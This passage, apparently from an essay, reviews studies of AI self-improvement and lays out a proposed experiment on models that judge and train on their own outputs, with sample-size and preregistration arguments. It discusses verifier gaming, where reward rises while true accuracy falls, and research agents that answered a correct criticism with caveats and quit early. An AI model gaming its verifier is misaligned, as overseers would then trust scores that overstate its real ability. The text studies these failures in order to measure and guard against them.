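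The researchers let the system evolve for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward functions had to teach the robot to walk forward. In the final test, the system had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, and the best way to do that is to jump. The table gives median test scores from five runs, where higher is better.

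| Method | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full method | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, as the researchers acknowledge. The version with a fixed meta agent probably failed for the same reason in most runs, since even guessing between "accept" and "reject" should score well above zero. On the robot task, which is a better comparison, the fixed meta agent achieved about half of the full method's gain, much as in the earlier coding experiment.

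The full method also did slightly better than the version that people had adapted to each task by hand, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Matching a hand-made procedure without the manual work is still a good result. (With only five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided version of the researchers' significance test can't give a p-value below 0.0625. Their other comparisons, which they report as significant at the 0.05 level, must therefore rest on a one-sided test, an approximation or more detailed data.)

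To measure the improver separately, they define

$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = S(A_k^{*}) - S(A)$$

where $M$ is the meta agent, $A$ is the starting task agent and $S$ is the test score. The meta agent may create up to $k$ new task agents, and $A_k^{*}$ is the one that does best on a separate validation set. The meta agent stays fixed while it does this. If an old meta agent raises a task agent's score from 20% to 25% in 50 attempts, and a new one raises the same task agent's score to 40%, then imp@50 has gone from 5 points to 20. The new meta agent is a better improver, however well or badly it would do at the task itself.

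Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving conference papers and robots and used them to produce agents that grade olympiad mathematics solutions. The hyperagents remained effective at producing better task agents. When the researchers tested the transferred meta agent and task agent separately, the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Further self-modification on the new task could add to the transferred gains.

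This is the clearest evidence here of a better improver, and it extends to a task that played no part in the evolution. The useful changes included a lasting memory of earlier attempts and a way to track performance. But the researchers deliberately made the first meta agent very simple, so some of the gain may come from adding features that a good engineer would have included from the start. If so, the gain will shrink once those features are in place. The researchers say that the results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They kept the language model, the tasks and the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing which agent to modify.

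### Rewriting without an outside score

All of these systems use benchmarks that people chose. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, removed the benchmark and let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations it designed and judged the results. It then either adopted the draft or declared it had finished.

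Across 54 runs, whether the loop stopped depended more on the model than on its instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in every run, Opus usually within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. In one run that Stroganov extended by hand, GPT-4o was still adding material such as "crisis de-escalation frameworks" at its 101st version. Neither stopping nor continuing is strong evidence of quality, because a model can stop when its prompt is good or when it has run out of ideas, and it can continue without improving. A loop of this kind needs an outside score to distinguish these cases.

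### Two rejected papers

AI research often lacks a simple score too, and an agent will have to do such research to build better AI systems. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that Peter Kirgis and colleagues ran in July 2026 with researchers who had written two papers but not published them. These researchers wrote down the main question of each paper. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and computing power for experiments to answer each question and write their own paper. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them.

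The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon abandoned these based on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. An AI reviewer available to the agents raised many of the objections that the experts made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

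Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' records support the verdict, because ignoring a correct criticism and leaving half the budget unspent are problems whatever the reviewer's taste.

A much larger experiment points in a similar direction. Over 12 weeks in the autumn of 2026, agents at 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on AI and related topics. People picked the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers without knowing which was which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that the agents' studies averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human papers, but scored slightly lower on novelty, at 7.05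 compared with 7.45.

These scores understate the difference in novelty. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The high marks for rigour also deserve some caution, because reviewing agents that read only the text of a study missed errors that running its code revealed.

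### TasteVal

The strongest opposing result comes from TasteVal, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026. It tests whether a model can choose good experiments and interpret the results. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) describes eight problems from AI development, including selecting training data, training models and making them resist hostile instructions. The model being tested proposes experiments, a coding agent that is the same for every model runs them, and the model receives the results before making its next proposal.

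P-Zero compared 20 models with the best attempts of 24 specialists who had worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Claude Opus 5.5 had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% as much experimental computation as the best human attempt to reach the same result. Its average cost per attempt was about a thirtieth of the specialists', according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026).

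This is consistent with the two rejected papers. In TasteVal, people had already chosen a problem and a measure of success, and the designers selected tasks with quick, easily checked results. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide which direction was worth pursuing, write the code, recognise when their evidence was too weak and turn it all into an argument. They also ran on an older model. Opus 5.5 might do better on the same questions, but TasteVal can't show whether it would, because it doesn't test most of what went wrong in that study.

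OpenAI's internal figures also show that agents' success rates vary widely with the type of work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

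A model that designs experiments well could be a valuable part of a better improver, but TasteVal doesn't show that it is one. No model in the test changed itself or trained a successor, and nobody measured whether the improvements made later ones easier to find. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still cites TasteVal as one reason to think full recursive self-improvement is now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He draws on its finding that the models' efficiency with experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025, with an estimated range of 1.7 to 5 months. The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months. Over ten months, the faster rate gives a tenfold gain and the slower one about 60%, so a forecast depends heavily on which of the two matters more for building the next model.

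## Experiments that would test the claim

Each of the main studies leaves out something that another includes. Qi and colleagues compared a model's own verdicts with an oracle's, but they did not test random verdicts and ran at most three rounds. Wang and colleagues ran 15 rounds, mostly within mathematics. Huan and colleagues tested transfer, but not from a loop in which the model judges its own outputs. One experiment could compare all three kinds of verdict over many rounds and test for transfer, and most of the parts it needs already exist.

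The experiment needs a starting model with public training data, such as OLMo, so that anyone can search the data for leaked test problems. It also needs a training task whose problems a program can generate in any quantity and score exactly, with too many possible answers for guessing to work. Strozzi's string programs would do. In each round, the model gets 2,000 new puzzles without solutions, writes eight programs for each and judges every program four times. GRPO then adjusts the weights. A run lasts 30 rounds, compared with the usual three to five.

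### Five arms with equal compute

| Arm | Verdicts that train the model |
|---|---|
| Own verdicts | The current model's judgments of its own answers |
| Frozen verifier | Judgments by an unchanging copy of the starting model |
| Oracle | The true results on hidden examples |
| Shuffled | The current model's own judgments, reassigned at random among the eight answers to each puzzle |
| Untrained | None, but the model gets the same compute as extra attempts at test time |

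The four trained arms start from identical weights, get the same puzzles in the same order, and use the same amount of compute on judging. Oracle verdicts take almost no compute, so the oracle arm also judges its own answers to match the other arms, although training ignores those judgments.

The comparison with the shuffled arm matters most. If the model accepts three of its eight answers to a puzzle, three still count as right after shuffling, but not necessarily the same three. The shuffled arm therefore gets the same practice at writing answers, on the same puzzles and with the same share of accepted answers. If the own-verdict arm does better, it must be because its verdicts picked out better answers.

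The shuffled arm may well improve too, as Qwen models did with random rewards. How much it improves probably depends on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo checkpoints from different stages of development on random rewards. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, while some random-reward runs from a later stage reached high accuracy. The right baseline is therefore the shuffled arm's final score rather than the starting model's score.

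Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier tests whether it helps to train the verifier along with the generator. If the frozen copy does equally well, the starting model already had all the judgment that the loop used. If it does better, the verifier being trained has drifted.

Comparing the oracle arm with the own-verdict arm shows how much errors in the verdicts lower the score. If both arms level off at the same score, better judgment wouldn't have helped, and the limit lies in the task, the model or the training method.

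The untrained model tests whether training bought anything that a longer search would not. A training run produces 480,000 answers and 1.92 million judgments. If a judgment costs about as much as an answer, and one ignores the cost of updating the weights, the untrained model can have 2.4 million extra attempts, or 500 for each of 4,800 test problems. It has to choose among its 500 answers by its own judgment, without the answer key. If its choices are as good as the trained model's single attempts, training has made the model cheaper to use but not more capable. (That can still be worth paying for, since the cost of training is spread over every later problem.)

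### Five test sets

Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that every paper on a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, openly or not. Readers care about a better score on school word problems only because the method might also work on some other, unspecified problem, which he calls the hidden challenge problem. He thinks standard benchmarks are very weak evidence that it will.

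A held-out half of the same benchmark is a weak test of whether gains generalise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that models trained on a benchmark's training problems scored nearly as well as models trained directly on its test problems. Training on the test problems should give a large advantage. If it doesn't, the two sets are probably so alike that success on one is weak evidence of ability on anything else.

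The experiment would therefore test every arm on five sets:

- **The training task.** New string puzzles of the same length as in training.
- **Harder instances.** Puzzles with four to eight building blocks, compared with at most three in training.
- **Unseen task families.** People who had no part in the training propose 20 kinds of task, such as spreadsheet formulas, timetables and logic puzzles. A lottery picks ten of them once training is over.
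- **Tasks written after training.** The writers start only when the final weights are fixed, and they follow the same instructions as the writers of an older, published set.
- **Work graded blind by people.** The model might explain a bug to a colleague or reconcile two conflicting reports. Graders compare two arms' answers without knowing which arm wrote which.

Newly written tasks guard against leaks, but they can be harder than the old ones. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which looks like overfitting. Experimenters can check this by also testing each model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the earlier model scores 10 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and the trained model scores 18 points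 lower, only the extra 8 points suggest a leak or overfitting.

### Measures beyond the score

At large $k$, pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. For tasks with short answers, the experiment could use Wen and colleagues' stricter version, in which a judge model also checks the reasoning. The judge assesses each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of its verdicts to be favourable. People should also check a sample of solutions from each arm, in case the judge's verdicts are biased towards the trained models' style.

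*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, a measure that needs no judge. It is the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. A problem that the model solves in 3 of 500 attempts counts towards pass@500 but not towards Cover@0.1, which requires 50 correct attempts. Plotting Cover@τ for every τ shows whether training made the model reliable on a few problems or slightly raised its low success rate on many.

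Averages can also hide gains and losses on individual problems, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found. For example, the base model and the trained model could each solve 700 of 1,200 problems within 500 attempts, even though the trained model solves 60 that the base model failed and fails 60 that the base model solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* therefore recommends reporting which problems the base model solved and the trained model did not.

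Some problems will enter or leave the solved set by luck. The researchers can measure this by giving the untrained model a second batch of 500 attempts. If the model solves 40 problems in the second batch that it didn't solve in the first, a gain of 60 after training is much weaker evidence of improvement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model.

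To measure retention, the researchers would test a fixed list of old skills every five rounds and calculate backward transfer. The most informative extra measure is how many examples a model needs to learn something new. The starting model and each arm's model after round 30 would train on a new task with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 labelled examples. If the starting model needs 1,000 examples to reach 70% accuracy and the trained model needs 300, the loop has reduced the number of examples needed for later learning. The two models should score about the same on the new task before this training, because a higher starting score could be mistaken for faster learning.

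### Separate judges and a record of outside information

None of the final scores may come from a verifier used in training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book about reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In each round of the proposed experiment, the researchers would compare the share of answers that the training verifier accepts with the share that are actually correct. The researchers who run the loop shouldn't see the results on the other test sets until the end, because they might otherwise change settings in response.

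The experiments would also record everything that enters the loop from outside. Even the own-verdict arm receives puzzles, a required answer format and decisions its developers make along the way. Each yes/no verdict from the oracle carries at most one bit, so a round with 16,000 answers brings in at most 16,000 bits. Once 90% of the answers are right, each verdict carries at most 0.47 bits on average, and the round brings in at most about 7,500. By Li and colleagues' theorem, the verdicts can add no more than this to the model's information about the task.

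The researchers can use the record for a further test. At round 15, they copy the weights from each oracle run and continue from them in three branches. The first carries on as before. The second replaces the oracle's verdicts with the model's own. The third makes the same change and also has the model write its own puzzles instead of being given new ones, which makes it a strictly closed loop.

If the branches without the oracle keep improving at the same rate as before, the model no longer depends on outside verdicts. If they level off at once, the oracle was driving the improvement. Qi and colleagues' results suggest the second outcome, since a self-judged round after an oracle round added very little, but one round is too few to tell.

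### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results we would expect from the own-verdict arm if each explanation were the only true one. "Skill acquisition" means that training produces abilities that the starting model lacked in practice and that carry over to other tasks.

| Measure | Sharpening | Skill acquisition | Verifier gaming | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task, one attempt | Rises, then levels off | Rises | Accepted share rises, true score stalls or falls | No change, since the puzzles are new |
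| Harder instances | Rise somewhat | Rise a lot | Stall or fall | No change |
| Unseen task families | Little change | Rise | Stall or fall | Rise only on published problems |
| Tasks written after training | Same gain as on older tasks | Same gain as on older tasks | Stall or fall | No gain |
| Blind human grades | Little change | Rise | Fall | No change |
| Solved within 500 attempts, reasoning checked | Same or fewer | More | Fewer | No change |
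| Old skills | Little change | Some improve | Some get worse | Little change |
| Examples needed for a new task | No change | Fewer | Same or more | No change |
| Gain in the shuffled arm | Possibly large | Small | Small | Large on published problems |
| Untrained model with 500 attempts | Catches up | Stays behind | Overtakes | Catches up |

Sharpening and skill acquisition are the hardest to tell apart. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that greater reliability at each step can be enough to solve long problems. A sharpened model could therefore do well on harder instances, and still outperform the untrained model given 500 attempts, without having learned a new kind of skill. Results on the unseen task families and the number of examples needed for a new task are better evidence, because more reliable string programming shouldn't help much with either.

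Contamination is hard to detect from the scores alone, because leaked problems can also produce a large gain under correct rewards. Contamination should produce a gain on published problems that disappears on newly written ones. A real result will probably be a mixture, such as sharpening on the training task with some gaming in later rounds. Using several measures helps because no single explanation can fit every possible pattern.

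### How many problems

A single attempt at each of 30 problems, the size of one year's AIME, is a very noisy test. If a model is right half the time, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine unchanged models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores on the 2024 AIME could swing by up to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on such a small test. Changing the computer also mattered, with differences of up to 8 points between computing clusters for the same model. All the arms should therefore take their tests on the same hardware and software.

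To detect a rise from accuracy $p_1$ to accuracy $p_2$ when each model answers its own independent set of problems, one needs

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\ \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

problems per arm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a rise from 50% to 53%, this comes to about 4,350.

The problems have to be independent, because ten variations on one puzzle provide far less information than ten different puzzles. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

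Giving every arm the same problems helps, because no arm can then be lucky enough to get an easier set. Several attempts per problem help too, because they average out luck in the answers. In Miller's formula, $n$ becomes

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\ \frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $K$ is the number of attempts per problem, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of a single attempt by each model. The remaining term, $\omega^2$, measures how much the gap between the two models' success rates varies from problem to problem. It is small when they find the same problems hard.

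Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each 1/6. If the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, $\omega^2$ is 1/12. The table gives the number of problems needed to detect a difference of three points.

| Design | Problems |
|---|---|
| Separate problems for each arm, one attempt | 4,350 per arm |
| Same problems, one attempt, correlation 0.5 | 3,630 |
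| Same problems, eight attempts, correlation 0.5 | 1,090 |
| Same problems, eight attempts, correlation 0.9 | 510 |

(Miller's own example uses a correlation of 0.5 but takes $\omega^2$ to be 1/9. It therefore arrives at 969 problems for unlimited attempts, where the correct figure is 727. His advice to use at least 1,000 is still sensible.)

With 1,200 problems in each of the four sets that a program can score, the experiment could detect a three-point difference between two trained models even at the lower correlation. The correlation between a model and its trained copy will probably be higher. The fifth set is more expensive because people have to read the answers. With 300 blind comparisons, the experiment could reliably detect a preference of 58% to 42%, but detecting one of 53% to 47% would take about 2,200.

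### How many training runs

More test problems only give a more precise score for one particular trained model. The same recipe with a different random seed produces a different model, and its score could be several points higher or lower. If the final scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$, detecting a difference of $\delta$ takes about

$$R = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\ \frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

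runs per arm. For a three-point difference, that means seven runs if $s$ is 2 points and 44 if it is 5. If $s$ is only 1 point the formula gives two, but four would be safer, because two runs are too few to estimate $s$ itself.

Published estimates of how much results vary between repeated training runs differ a lot. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on code three times and found standard deviations below 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1 point for 7-billion-parameter models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed affected a 35-billion-parameter model more than any change to its data or training recipe. Vinitsky points out that even 50 seeds can be too few to support a statistically significant claim in reinforcement learning. The experiment would therefore need a short pilot first to measure this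 variation.

The seed may explain only a small part of the variation between runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents on three separate batches of data with eight seeds each. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the batch or remained unexplained. The proposed experiment should therefore vary the puzzles as well as the seed between runs, but use the same puzzles for every arm within a run.

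Eight runs per arm would be enough if the standard deviation is no more than about 2 points. That makes 32 full training runs. If each takes about as long as R-Zero did to peak in StudyBench, the total is roughly 16,000 GPU-hours, plus the extra branches and the testing. That is expensive for a university group but little compared with what the leading companies spend on training.

### Rules fixed beforehand

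Four comparisons on each of five test sets make 20 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The researchers should therefore name one main outcome before they start and treat the other comparisons as supporting evidence. The obvious choice is the difference between the own-verdict and shuffled arms on unseen task families after round 30.

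*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends posting the hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a public website that records the date. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers wrote a plan that fixed the stopping rules, the margins and how to break ties, and they kept the test data sealed until the plan was final. But they recorded the date only in their own private repository, so outsiders can't verify it.

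The most important rule for testing a self-improvement loop is that every run should continue for all 30 rounds. The main result should come from the last round, even if an earlier one was better. If a run collapses into nonsense, its score should stay in the average. A developer can stop at the best round only if the stopping rule uses information available at the time, and the researchers should report that result separately.

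Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect an experiment from faults in its test setup. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) compared critic models from two companies on how well they wrote tests to catch planted bugs. An early analysis found a difference between the models with a p-value of about $10^{-65}$, but nearly all of the difference came from an output limit that cut off the wordier model's replies. The same could easily happen in the proposed experiment, because training often changes the length of a model's answers. The researchers should count cut-off answers in every arm and let outsiders inspect the raw output.

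His first experiment also had a flaw that the plan had not ruled out. Each arm began by writing its own tests, so some arms may have had a better start. In the second experiment, all arms continued from the same saved tests, as the proposed arms and branches continue from the same weights.

### What a finite run can and can't show

No experiment of this kind can prove open-ended improvement. Hughes and colleagues quote a definition by Sigaud and colleagues, under which a process is open-ended if at any time something new to the observer still lies ahead. A loop that improves for 30 rounds might stop at round 31. A finite run also cannot disprove open-endedness in this sense, because a loop stuck for ten rounds might still produce something new later.

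A predicted plateau is different, because it says what will happen by a certain date. Suppose that someone fits a curve like Sun and colleagues' to the first 15 rounds and predicts a further gain of no more than 2 points by round 30. The possible results are then:

| Gain from round 15 to round 30 | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3.0 to 7.0 | The prediction was wrong |
| 1 point | 0.2 to 1.8 | Any gain was within the predicted limit |
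| 2 points | −1.9 to 5.9 | The data can't decide |

The middle row shows why the margin has to be fixed in advance. The gain is statistically significant, so someone could report it as continued improvement, even though it is exactly what the plateau theory predicted. The gain in the last row isn't significant, but that doesn't show that the loop has levelled off.

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated evolving systems, have struggled with the same problem for decades. A test for unbounded evolution has existed since 1998, but according to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), hardly anyone uses it, and its measures don't show how a system became open-ended. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that the field still has no agreed definition, and describes biological evolution as effectively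 open-ended on geological timescales. An experiment on a self-improving model could also support, at most, a claim with a timescale, such as that the loop kept producing transferable gains for 30 rounds.

The result would also apply only to the loop and model tested. If all eight runs levelled off, that would be evidence against this way of judging and training at this size, but a larger model might judge itself much better, as Gemma 3 12B did in Qi and colleagues' experiment. A positive result would need repeating with another model family, because gains on Qwen have often failed to appear elsewhere. Ten task families, even if chosen by lottery, are a small sample of the work people might want a model to do, so Vinitsky's hidden challenge problem could still lie outside them.
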